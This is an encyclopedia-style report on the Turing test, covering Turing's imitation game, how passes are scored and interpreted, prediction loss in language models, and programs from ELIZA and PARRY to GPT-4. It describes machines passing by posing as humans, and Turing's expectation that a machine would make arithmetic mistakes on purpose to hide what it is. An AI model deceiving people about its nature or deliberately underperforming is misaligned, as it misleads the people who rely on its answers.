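# The Turing test as a criterion for general intelligence, and what predicting dialogue requires

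## The imitation game, and what it means to predict a conversation

The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person through text alone. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, under the name "imitation game", to replace the question of whether machines can think. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since then about what passing the test would show. Since 2025, language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have passed controlled versions of the test in conversations of five and 15 minutes, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

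Language models learn by predicting text, one small piece at a time. Their success has therefore linked Turing's question to the question of how much a system has to know about the world to predict what people will say about it.

### The game of 1950

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and replaced it within a paragraph with a guessing game. He thought it absurd to define "machine" and "think" by common usage, because an opinion poll could then settle the question.

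Turing first describes the game with three human players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex, sits in another. C knows the two only as X and Y and must work out which is the man and which is the woman by asking them questions. A tries to make C answer wrongly, so if C asks about the length of his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. B tries to help C. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because A can write the same thing. The players type their answers so that their voices and handwriting don't give them away, ideally using a teleprinter, a typewriter that prints at the far end of a wire.

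Turing then has a machine take A's part and asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as when a man played it. He wrote that this question replaces the original one, "Can machines think?"

Read literally, this requires the machine to pass as a woman, and a few scholars read it that way. But later in the paper Turing gives B's part to a man. Jack Copeland, a philosopher who wrote an introduction to Turing's paper for a 2004 edition, concludes that the machine only has to pass as a human being, and nearly everyone who has run the test has taken it that way. On Copeland's account, the man-and-woman game still provides the score for comparison, which is how often a human impostor fools the interrogator.

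Communicating by text hides the players' voices and also serves Turing's aim of separating a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. The interrogator can still type questions on almost any subject. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines, a chess problem, and the sum 34,957 + 70,764. The witness waits about 30 seconds before answering 105,621, but the correct answer is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later says he expects a machine built for the game to make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

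### What counts as a pass

The most quoted numbers in Turing's paper are a forecast, not part of the rules. Turing believed that in about fifty years, so around 2000, computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. Many people have since treated this as the pass mark, so that a machine passes by fooling 30% of its judges. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) separates the forecast from the criterion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the duration as adjustable settings of the test. In a 1952 radio discussion, recounted in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Turing estimated that machines would need "at least 100 years" to have any hope of succeeding under unrestricted questioning.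 He could hardly have said so if 70% after five minutes had been all he meant by success.

Turing did not specify how long a game should last or how many games should be played. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, describes three rival ways of scoring, which can give different results for the same machine. Suppose interrogators take a machine for the human in 35% of games. It passes under the rule drawn from Turing's forecast but fails under a rule that requires it to beat chance, since it would need more than 50%. If the standard is the man-and-woman game, the result depends on how often men in that game pass for women.

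The number of witnesses also matters. In a three-party test, the interrogator questions a human and a machine and must decide which is the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine, so blind guessing gives a win rate of 50%. In a two-party test, the interrogator questions one witness and judges it human or machine. Turing compared this form of the game, "with the player B omitted", to an oral examination. In the radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), he replaced the interrogator with a jury that sometimes faces a man and sometimes a machine, and a "considerable proportion" of the jury must be fooled by the pretence.

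Proudfoot reports that Turing himself saw a weakness in the two-party form. He worried that jurors, afraid of looking foolish, would call every witness a machine without proper thought. A juror who does this avoids being fooled without telling machines and people apart. So the rate at which judges call a machine human means little without the rate at which they call real people human. If judges called the machine human 50% of the time and real people human 65% of the time, the machine's score would look like chance, yet the judges would be telling the two apart to some degree. Side-by-side comparison removes most of this problem, because general suspicion gives the interrogator no reason to choose one witness over the other.

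In either form, a machine passes when a particular judge fails to find a difference, using the questions that judge thought of and the time available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, longer questioning, a more expert interrogator, a more skilled human opponent, and many independent sessions all make a pass stronger evidence.

When judges in an imitation game score no better than chance, they may be unable to tell the human from the machine, or the experiment may have had too few rounds to show that they can. Wellyanto and colleagues had people chat with a friend and with a language model imitating that friend. The interrogators picked the real friend in 13 of 20 rounds, or 65%. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 26% of the time, so the result does not rule out guessing, but it does not establish it either. Reaching the usual 5% threshold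 for statistical significance would take at least 15 correct answers in 20 rounds, and interrogators with a true accuracy of 65% would get that many in only about a quarter of such experiments.

### Definition, guarantee or evidence

If a machine passes a demanding version of the Turing test, the conclusion we can draw depends on how we interpret the test, and claims in the literature vary widely in strength.

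The boldest reading of the test is that it defines intelligence, so that being intelligent means being able to pass. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the computer scientist John McCarthy read Turing this way in 1956. Under this definition anything intelligent must be able to pass, so one intelligent thing that fails would refute it. It is easy to imagine one, such as an intelligent machine that refused to lie and so lost as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine. Turing allowed that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but was quite unlike what a person does, and he said on the radio that he didn't want to define thinking at all. Few people have openly defended the definition, though many objections to the test make sense only against it.

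A more modest claim is that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so some intelligent things may fail. Copeland compares passing to spontaneous breathing, which guarantees that a patient is alive, although a patient can be alive without it. An unintelligent machine that passes would refute this claim. Shannon and McCarthy imagined one that looks up its responses in a table covering every possible course of the conversation. This imaginary machine is enough to refute the claim if passing must guarantee intelligence in every conceivable world. Copeland replies that Turing needed the guarantee to hold only in the actual world, where nobody could store or search such a table.

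The weakest reading treats a pass as evidence, something that makes intelligence more probable without settling the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds this in Turing's own wording, and the rule for updating probabilities, Bayes' theorem, shows how it works:

odds of intelligence after a pass = odds before × (chance that an intelligent machine passes ÷ chance that an unintelligent one passes)

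As an invented example, if intelligent machines pass 80% of the time and unintelligent ones 20%, a pass multiplies the odds that a machine is intelligent by four. If careless judges let 60% of the unintelligent machines pass, it multiplies those odds by only 1.33. Treating a pass as evidence in this way is the easiest reading to defend, because a single counterexample cannot refute it. It also leaves the most work to do, because someone has to estimate how likely an unintelligent machine is to pass, and that depends on what kinds of machine people can build.

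This report has so far used the word "intelligence" for several things. Turing wrote mostly about thinking. General intelligence is the ability to do well across many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. The test is relevant to it because the interrogator may bring up almost anything, but only to the extent that typed words can show the ability. Understanding is harder to define. Some people use the word for a set of abilities, such as explaining a line of verse and handling the follow-up question. Oral examiners test these abilities when they want to know whether a student has merely learnt the answers "parrot fashion". Other people use it for a state that no outward ability guarantees.

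Consciousness is the capacity to feel. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that consciousness is mysterious, but he did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before asking how a machine would do in the game. Consciousness, language use and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems may not always occur together. An animal that cannot use language may feel pain, and a system might solve unfamiliar problems without feeling anything. Evidence about one of these properties may therefore not be evidence about the others.

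### Next-token prediction and its cost

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. A token is often a word or part of one. After "Do you play", for example, a model might give "chess" a probability of 1/4 and "the" 1/8, and the probabilities across its whole vocabulary add up to 1.

When the real next token turns up, one can score the prediction. The score is minus the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that the model gave to that token, and the unit is the bit. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, 1/4 costs 2 bits and 1/8 costs 3, while a token that the model was certain of costs nothing. Suppose a reply has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2 as they came. Multiplied together, these make the probability of the whole reply 1/128. The costs add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 bits, an average of 1.75 bits per token. This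 average is the prediction loss, or cross-entropy. For a text of T tokens, writing p(t) for the probability that the model gave to token number t after reading everything before it:

loss = −(1/T) × [log₂ p(1) + log₂ p(2) + … + log₂ p(T)]

A lower total is better. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the total is the smallest number of bits needed to store the text for a reader who has the same model, so a better predictor is also a better compressor.

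Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, which expresses the loss as a number of equally likely options. A loss of 1 bit gives a perplexity of 2, equivalent to picking between two equally likely tokens each time, and a loss of 2 bits gives a perplexity of 4. The four-token reply has a perplexity of about 3.4.

No predictor can reach zero loss on every text, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The best forecast for a fair coin gives each side a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit per toss. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 3/4 has a loss of only 0.415 bits on heads but 2 bits on tails, or about 1.21 on average. Average loss is lowest when the stated probabilities match the real frequencies, so overconfidence increases a model's average loss.

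Loss is meaningful only when measured on text that the model did not train on, since otherwise a good score might reflect memory. Comparing models also requires testing them all on the same text, because some texts are more predictable than others. OpenAI's recent comparison of 13 of its models met both conditions by using one fixed, held-out dataset drawn from the company's own code (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

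The loss rewards a model for predicting what the writer wrote, whether or not it was true. In Turing's faulty sum, for example, the fourth digit of the answer should be 7, but Turing printed 6. If each digit is a token, a predictor that can tell only that some digit comes next gives each of the ten a probability of 1/10, for a loss of 3.3 bits. One that adds correctly and puts 15/16 on the 7 has at most 1/16 left for the 6, so its loss is at least 4 bits. On most printed sums, the predictor that adds correctly would have a much lower loss. To have the lower loss here as well, it would have to give more probability to this witness making a mistake.

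### From predicting replies to giving them

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they start with a network whose weights, or internal settings, are random. They have it predict each token of a text from the ones before, compute the loss, and adjust the weights to make the text slightly more probable. They repeat this over an enormous body of writing. Nobody programs in the rules of chess or the form of a sonnet. If the model learns them, it is because they help predict the text.

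Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model produces its own outputs, and training adjusts the weights to favour those that score well. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that methods other than pretraining mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training the predictor, a view set out in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

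Reinforcement learning shifts a language model's probabilities towards outputs that earned reward, so they no longer simply estimate what a human writer would put next. Modern chatbots are trained this way, so prediction alone may not explain how well they do on the Turing test.

The model writes in the same way before and after that reshaping. It computes probabilities for the next token, a token is drawn according to them, and the model predicts again with that token added to the text. If a model's probabilities exactly matched those of human witnesses at every step of every conversation, its replies would follow the same statistics as human replies, and no interrogator could do better than chance.

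Real models do not reach the lowest possible loss on human replies, and small shortfalls add up. If a model's loss is 0.01 bits per token above the minimum, a judge who knew both sets of probabilities exactly would gain on average 0.01 bits of evidence from each token a person wrote. After 1,000 tokens that makes 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the writer was human. Human judges do not know these probabilities, so a machine can pass with them even when its measured loss still shows a gap. The machine also only needs to resemble one believable person, which is easier than matching everybody. A good result on either win rate or prediction loss does not guarantee a good result on the other.

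Whether being indistinguishable from a person in conversation implies understanding is a separate question from whether good prediction implies a world model. A world model is an internal structure that represents the state of some part of the world and how it changes, and that the system uses. The question about prediction would hardly arise for a machine that looked up stored replies, but it bears on the question about understanding when a system generates its replies by predicting them. If predicting people well takes a model of the things they talk about, an interrogator who cannot spot the machine may be seeing the effects of such a model. If the statistics of text are enough, a system without a world model could produce the same conversation, and passing the test would be much weaker evidence of understanding.

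## How the test has been used as a benchmark since 1950

The first program to hold a typed conversation had almost no knowledge of the world, but some users were very hard to convince that it wasn't human. Over the next fifty years, people who ran versions of Turing's test kept finding that a weak program could do well if its builder gave it a character with an excuse for odd answers.

### ELIZA and PARRY

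Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program ELIZA in the mid-1960s. He explained how it worked in *ELIZA* (1966), hoping readers would then stop being impressed by it.

ELIZA scans a typed sentence from left to right for keywords. Each keyword has templates for splitting the sentence into parts, and each template has rules for reassembling them. One template matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". It splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule drops the first part, swaps the pronouns and adds a stock phrase at the front, producing "What makes you think I hate you". The rule doesn't use the meaning of "hate", so ELIZA would repeat any other word in its place the same way.

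Some keywords outrank others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", so ELIZA prints a question about whom in particular the user has in mind. If a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a filler such as "Please go on" or reuses something from earlier in the conversation. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a user typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and ELIZA replied "Your boyfriend made you come here". Much later the user typed only "Bullies", and ELIZA printed a question about whether that had anything to do with the boyfriend. The program had stored a reworded copy of the earlier sentence because it contained "my", and it used that copy to produce this seemingly insightful reply when it found no keyword in "Bullies".

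Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can pose as knowing almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist responds "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. The patient supplies the knowledge and purpose that the program lacks, so the program could be simple. Lane, Hay and colleagues restored the original from a printout found in Weizenbaum's papers and got it running again in December 2024 (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025). It came to about 2,600 lines of code, including the supporting functions.

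PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built at Stanford, simulated a patient. It checked each sentence from the interviewer for signs of hostility, adjusted three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust, and picked a prewritten reply to match. For example, an insult raised the anger number, and a high enough value led to a retort such as "Do you know what you are doing?"

In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients…* (1972), Colby and Hilf had eight psychiatrists interview a real paranoid patient and a program that simulated paranoia. The interviews were by teletype, and the psychiatrists did not know that one of the two was a program. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and 100 computer scientists and asked which was which. Among those who replied, 21 of 41 psychiatrists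 and 32 of 67 computer scientists were right. Both groups did about as well as chance, although with only 41 answers the psychiatrists' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 67%.

This was an easier test than Turing's. The judges could not ask questions themselves, and the interviewers had no reason to try to expose a machine. An assistant also retyped misspelled questions so that PARRY could process them, according to Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974). The chapter records the interviewers' comments on each reply, some of which were generous. When one psychiatrist asked PARRY whether it had been trying to avoid the underworld, it answered "No one has any power over gangsters". The psychiatrist noticed that this did not follow, and supposed that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly. Colby and Hilf accepted that PARRY would fail if expert judges did the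 interviewing.

Weizenbaum responded to PARRY with a parody. He claimed to have a model of infantile autism that behaved exactly as a patient would, by not responding at all, and that would run on a typewriter with no computer attached. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, quotes the parody and uses the name "PARRY's finesse" for the trick of simulating a character whom people expect to talk nonsense, so that nonsense doesn't give the program away.

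### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner sponsored the first regular Turing test contest. On 8 November 1991, at the Computer Museum in Boston, ten judges held typed conversations with six programs and two people. The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass as human under open questioning, so they gave each program and person one declared topic, such as Burgundy wine or Shakespeare. The judges had to keep to that topic and avoid "trickery or guile". Equipment failures and press deadlines cut the conversations from about 15 minutes to about seven.

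Each judge ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human and marked where they thought the computers ended and the people began. Both people ranked, on average, as more human than all six programs. The judges mistook a program for a person in eight of 60 judgements. Five of those mistakes were about the winner, an entry by Joseph Weintraub whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Three judges mistook the Shakespeare expert for a computer, at least one because they thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

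Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee, thought Weintraub had found a clever loophole. Weintraub's program used ELIZA's techniques, often clumsily, but when it repeated a judge's sentence with the pronouns mangled, this could pass for whimsy. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish, which the rules did not allow, to see whether the program repeated it later.

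Shieber objected to restricted topics mainly because they don't make the task any smaller. Even if the topic is Washington, DC, a visitor might ask about its crime, its food, its architecture or the marmosets in its zoo, and a witness needs ordinary language and knowledge to answer. The rules did restrict the judges' freedom to probe. Turing's argument depended on that freedom, so success under these rules no longer supported his conclusion. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat similarly complained in Discover (1992) that the more one restricts the questions, the harder it is to tell whether something is intelligent.

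Shieber also thought the contest had come far too early. He imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight founded in 1492. The first winner puts springs on his shoes, and the next year his rivals build bigger springs, because nobody can invent the wing in twelve months. He argued that a prize works when the task lies just beyond current technology. His example was the prize for human-powered flight that Henry Kremer set up in 1959, which a team won in 1977.

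The Loebner organisers allowed unrestricted conversation from 1995 and later gave judges more time, up to 25 minutes from 2010. No program ever won either of the larger prizes, $25,000 and $100,000, that Loebner offered for fooling the judges outright. In the last contest, in 2019, visitors knew they were talking to programs, so it was no longer a Turing test. Steve Worswick won his fifth title that year with Mitsuku, according to Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019).

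### Eugene Goostman and the 2029 bet

Eugene Goostman was a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine. In 2012, at a contest at Bletchley Park, England, it convinced 29% of the judges in five-minute conversations. In June 2014, at the Royal Society in London, it convinced 10 of 30 judges (33%). The organiser, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

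Warwick used the 30% pass mark that people had drawn from Turing's forecast. Two fewer votes would have left Goostman below it. Other programs had already beaten that mark. For example, Weintraub's program won the votes of five out of ten judges in 1991, and a version of the chatbot Cleverbot won 59% of 1,334 votes in 2011.

Goostman's age and nationality excused both its ignorance and its bad English. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" and changed the subject. Suppose a program gives an answer like that half the time, and an adult native speaker one time in 100. The answer then multiplies the odds that the witness is a machine by 50. If a joking teenager writing in a second language would give such an answer one time in five, the answer multiplies the odds by only 2.5. These invented numbers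 illustrate how a persona can make the same mistake much weaker evidence. Judges would have needed many more questions to reach the same confidence, but they had only five minutes.

The announcement drew attention to a public bet. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil later said the money would go to a charity of the winner's choice. He did not think Goostman had won him the bet, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014).

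The rules, in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are much stricter than Warwick's. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. A committee with one member from each side and a third from the middle ground picks the judges and the human witnesses. All four witnesses may invent their life stories. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

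- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- Each judge also ranks the four witnesses from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking guards against gullible judges. If the judges called everyone human, the computer would meet the first condition, but it would still fail if they ranked it the least human of the four.

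The bet runs to the end of 2029, and Kurzweil can win it earlier if a computer passes under these rules. The tests passed in 2025 and 2026 used much shorter conversations, so they don't settle the bet.

### The Winograd schema challenge

By the early 2010s some researchers wanted a test that a program couldn't pass by charming judges or adopting a persona. In 2012 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a multiple-choice test, in which an evasive joke would earn no credit. It consists of pairs of sentences and is named after Terry Winograd, who published the best-known example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The machine has to choose whom "they" refers to. In this version "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. The grammar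 is the same in both versions, so Levesque argued that a machine would need common sense about councils and protests to get both right.

The challenge looked hard for a few years. In a 2016 contest the best program got 58% right, when guessing would have scored about 45%. Language models then solved it by prediction. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le, at Google, replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and checked which version a language model gave a higher probability. For Winograd's sentence, they compared "because the city councilmen feared violence" with "because the demonstrators feared violence". With no training on the task, the method answered 63.7% of a standard set of 273 questions correctly. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, gave a stronger model extra training on tens of thousands of similar sentences and reached 90.1%.

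The same team also found that some questions were easier than they looked. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a model can choose the lions simply because "lions" and "predators" often occur together. Levesque's format had removed the need for a judge who could be fooled, but a high score could still come partly from word association rather than common sense.

### Language models take the test, 2023–2024

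Language models also changed the Turing test, because a developer could now give a program a character by describing it in a written instruction, or prompt. In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs ran "Human or Not", an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted with either a person or a language model playing a character. Each chat lasted two minutes, which left room for only a few messages. "Human or Not? A Gamified Approach to the Turing Test" reports that players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but mistook the model for a person in about 40% of the games against one.

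Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at UC San Diego, ran longer games. In their first study, which began in 2023, interrogators judged the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games, while people scored 66%. A second study in 2024 used five-minute, two-party games. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, give the rates of correct identification, from which these results follow:

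| Witness | Judged human |
|---|---|
| People | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% |
| ELIZA | 22% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, which Jones and Bergen counted as a pass because it was no worse than chance. But the interrogators judged real people to be human noticeably more often, so they could still tell the two apart to some extent. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, provides a baseline of 22% with the same interrogators, and GPT-4 scored well above it. Temtsin and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's prompt asked for a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously, which is close to Eugene Goostman's character.

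Temtsin and colleagues ran a trial at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, following Turing's 1950 description as closely as they could. Interrogators compared a person with GPT-4-Turbo, a cheaper variant of GPT-4, with no time limit. They identified the machine in 36 of 37 games (97%). For comparison, the team also ran Turing's original game between a man and a woman. Interrogators identified the man in only 16 of 37 games (43%), which is no better than guessing. The model therefore failed the test whether its result is compared with chance or with that of a man pretending to be a woman.

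The team thought the lack of a time limit helped explain why they reached the opposite conclusion from Jones and Bergen. Their games against the model lasted 14 minutes on average, and only four of the 74 games of both kinds ended within five minutes. Game length did not predict whether an interrogator was right, but interrogators made only one mistake in the games against the model, so those games could hardly have shown an effect. The different conclusions could also be due to the interrogators having a real person to compare with the model, or to the prompt, which asked for formal language in replies of up to two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors. The prompt also told the model to pause before answering, but a prompt alone cannot make a language model delay its messages. The trial showed that this model was easy to catch with this prompt, but not how it would have done with a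 better one.

### What laboratories measure instead

AI companies now mostly report how well their models do on tasks with checkable results. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test released in March 2026, gives a model small interactive puzzles without instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve every puzzle, while the leading models scored under 1%. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

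Neither low score lasted long. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The 30-point difference between Astra's two runs shows that the software around a model can greatly affect its score, as the prompt did in the Turing tests. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

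The Turing test lasted far longer than its successors. Systems first passed it under controlled conditions 75 years after Turing's paper, whereas they reached 90% on the Winograd schema challenge in about seven years. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to most of the available marks in eight months. Progress on the Remote Labor Index has been slower, and after 13 months the best agent still cannot complete most of its projects.

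The Turing test's long life reflects the state of the technology more than the quality of the test, since for most of those 75 years nobody had a serious entrant. The newer benchmarks are much closer to what machines can already do, as Shieber thought a prize should be, so machines should pass them sooner. They also show partial progress, whereas the Loebner contest could reward better tricks for decades without showing whether anyone was closer to a method that could work. The Turing test does have one advantage over a fixed set of tasks, which is that an interrogator who learns how the machines behave can change the questions.

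## The view that passing is good evidence of thought

The strongest case for the Turing test rests on the interrogator's freedom to ask anything. René Descartes relied on the same freedom about three centuries before Turing to argue that machines cannot think.

### Descartes' criterion and his prediction

In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes asked how anyone could tell a machine that looked and moved like a person from a real person. He accepted that a machine could utter words, for example by asking what you want if you touch it in one place and crying out in pain if you touch it in another. But he held that no machine could arrange words in different ways to answer whatever anyone says to it, as even the dullest person can.

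Descartes thought a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each thing it does, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion. He concluded that nobody could fit enough arrangements into one machine to handle every situation. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett points out that Descartes could not picture a machine with millions of fast parts.

Descartes claimed that only a thinking thing can converse like this, and that no machine ever will. Turing accepted conversation as the criterion but rejected the prediction about machines. His paper doesn't mention Descartes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites archival evidence that Turing knew of the argument when he wrote the paper. An older version of the entry suggests that Descartes would have accepted the Turing test as a good check on his confidence that machines cannot think.

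Computers undercut Descartes' reason for the prediction. A digital computer needs only a new program for a new task, and Turing pointed out that one computer with enough storage and speed can do the work of any other. A machine also doesn't need a huge number of parts to have a huge number of possible states. The Manchester computer stored about 165,000 bits, each 0 or 1, so it had 2 to the power of 165,000 possible states, a number about 50,000 digits long.

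### Turing's replies to the doubters

Most of the objections Turing answered were reasons to think no machine could do well in the game. Critics told him that a machine would never have a sense of humour, learn from experience, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which did one narrow job. He compared the mistake to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. *Machines will think* (Gonçalves, 2020) quotes a passage from 1948 in which Turing had already written that the limited machinery in use until about 1940 encouraged such beliefs about machines.

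Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, though he expected critics to attribute the surprise to his own mind. He gave a better reply later in the paper, where he proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and teaching it. He wrote that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, and developers of language models are in much the same position today.

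Another objection came from mathematical logic. Turing had proved that for any digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, there are yes-or-no questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer. Some people concluded that the human mind is superior. Turing replied that nobody had proved people free of such limits, and that people also give plenty of wrong answers. Such a question would also be of little use in the game because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, the interrogator would need detailed knowledge of the machine's program to write it.

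Another objection was that the nervous system varies continuously, whereas a digital computer jumps between separate states. Turing answered with the differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine that gives slightly inexact results. If asked for the value of pi, a digital computer imitating this machine could choose at random among numbers close to 3.14, and the interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two apart. This is a good reason to think that a digital machine could pass. It doesn't show that the machine would be thinking, a criticism the encyclopedia entry also makes. If thought required a continuous brain, a digital machine that passed would only show that the test was bad.

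Turing also believed that the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. He proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room" to keep telepathy from affecting the test.

### Why conversation counts as evidence

The objection from consciousness would apply even if a machine passed the test. Jefferson had said that a machine's sonnet would count only if the machine wrote it because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. Almost nobody accepts that second conclusion. People follow what Turing called the "polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expected most of his critics to accept the test rather than give up the convention.

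Jefferson had also called the artificial signalling of emotion "an easy contrivance". Turing took him to mean something like a machine that plays a recording of a sonnet, and invented an oral examination to show how much more a conversation could require. The witness has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan. The witness agrees, but says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Under further questioning, the witness says that Dickens's Mr Pickwick reminds it of Christmas in a way. The interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

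A recording would fail at the first of these questions. A student who had memorised a note on the poem's metre might answer it, but the next question rules out metre as a reason, and the one after that challenges the student's last answer. The interrogator can keep asking about things the witness hasn't prepared for.

Turing never laid out his case in numbered steps, but it comes to something like this:

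1. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts directly, so we credit other people with thought because of what they say and do.
2. A machine that passes a demanding test says the kinds of things that lead us to credit people with thought.
3. Nothing else we know about the machine cancels this evidence.
4. So we have good reason to credit the machine with thought.

The third step is the hardest to defend. Besides hearing what other people say, we know that they have brains like ours, and each of us knows from experience that such a brain can think. We don't have this further evidence for a machine. A defender of the test can reply that people credited one another with thought long before they knew what brains do, and would probably do the same for a visitor from another planet who could converse. This shows that we can have good evidence of thought without a similar brain, but what we learn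 about a machine's workings might still count against it. The best-known objections to the test, the Chinese room and the lookup-table machine, both describe workings that seem to cancel the evidence from conversation.

### A substitute question and an inductive test

Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with another question instead of defining thinking. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but admitted he couldn't drop it altogether, because people would disagree about whether the new question was a fair replacement. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes him as saying in the 1952 radio discussion that if he had to define thinking, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing" in his head.

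Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*, objects that replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the test changes the subject. We can observe what a machine does, he says, but thinking is an internal state. Dennett, in *Turing's Brainchild*, calls Turing's move scientific because whatever thinking is, it should have effects that others can observe. He compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it obvious whether the ball went through. The two positions are compatible if passing the test is treated as evidence of thought, in the way that a doctor treats a fever as evidence of an infection and not as the infection itself.

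In 1976, the philosopher James Moor proposed interpreting a pass in the Turing test as good evidence of thought. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this the inductive view and contrasts it with two others. The behaviourist view is that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. The response-dependence view is that whether a machine thinks depends on how people react to it in the test. Moor defended the inductive view again in 2001, against the common idea that Turing had defined thinking operationally, that is, by the procedure for detecting it.

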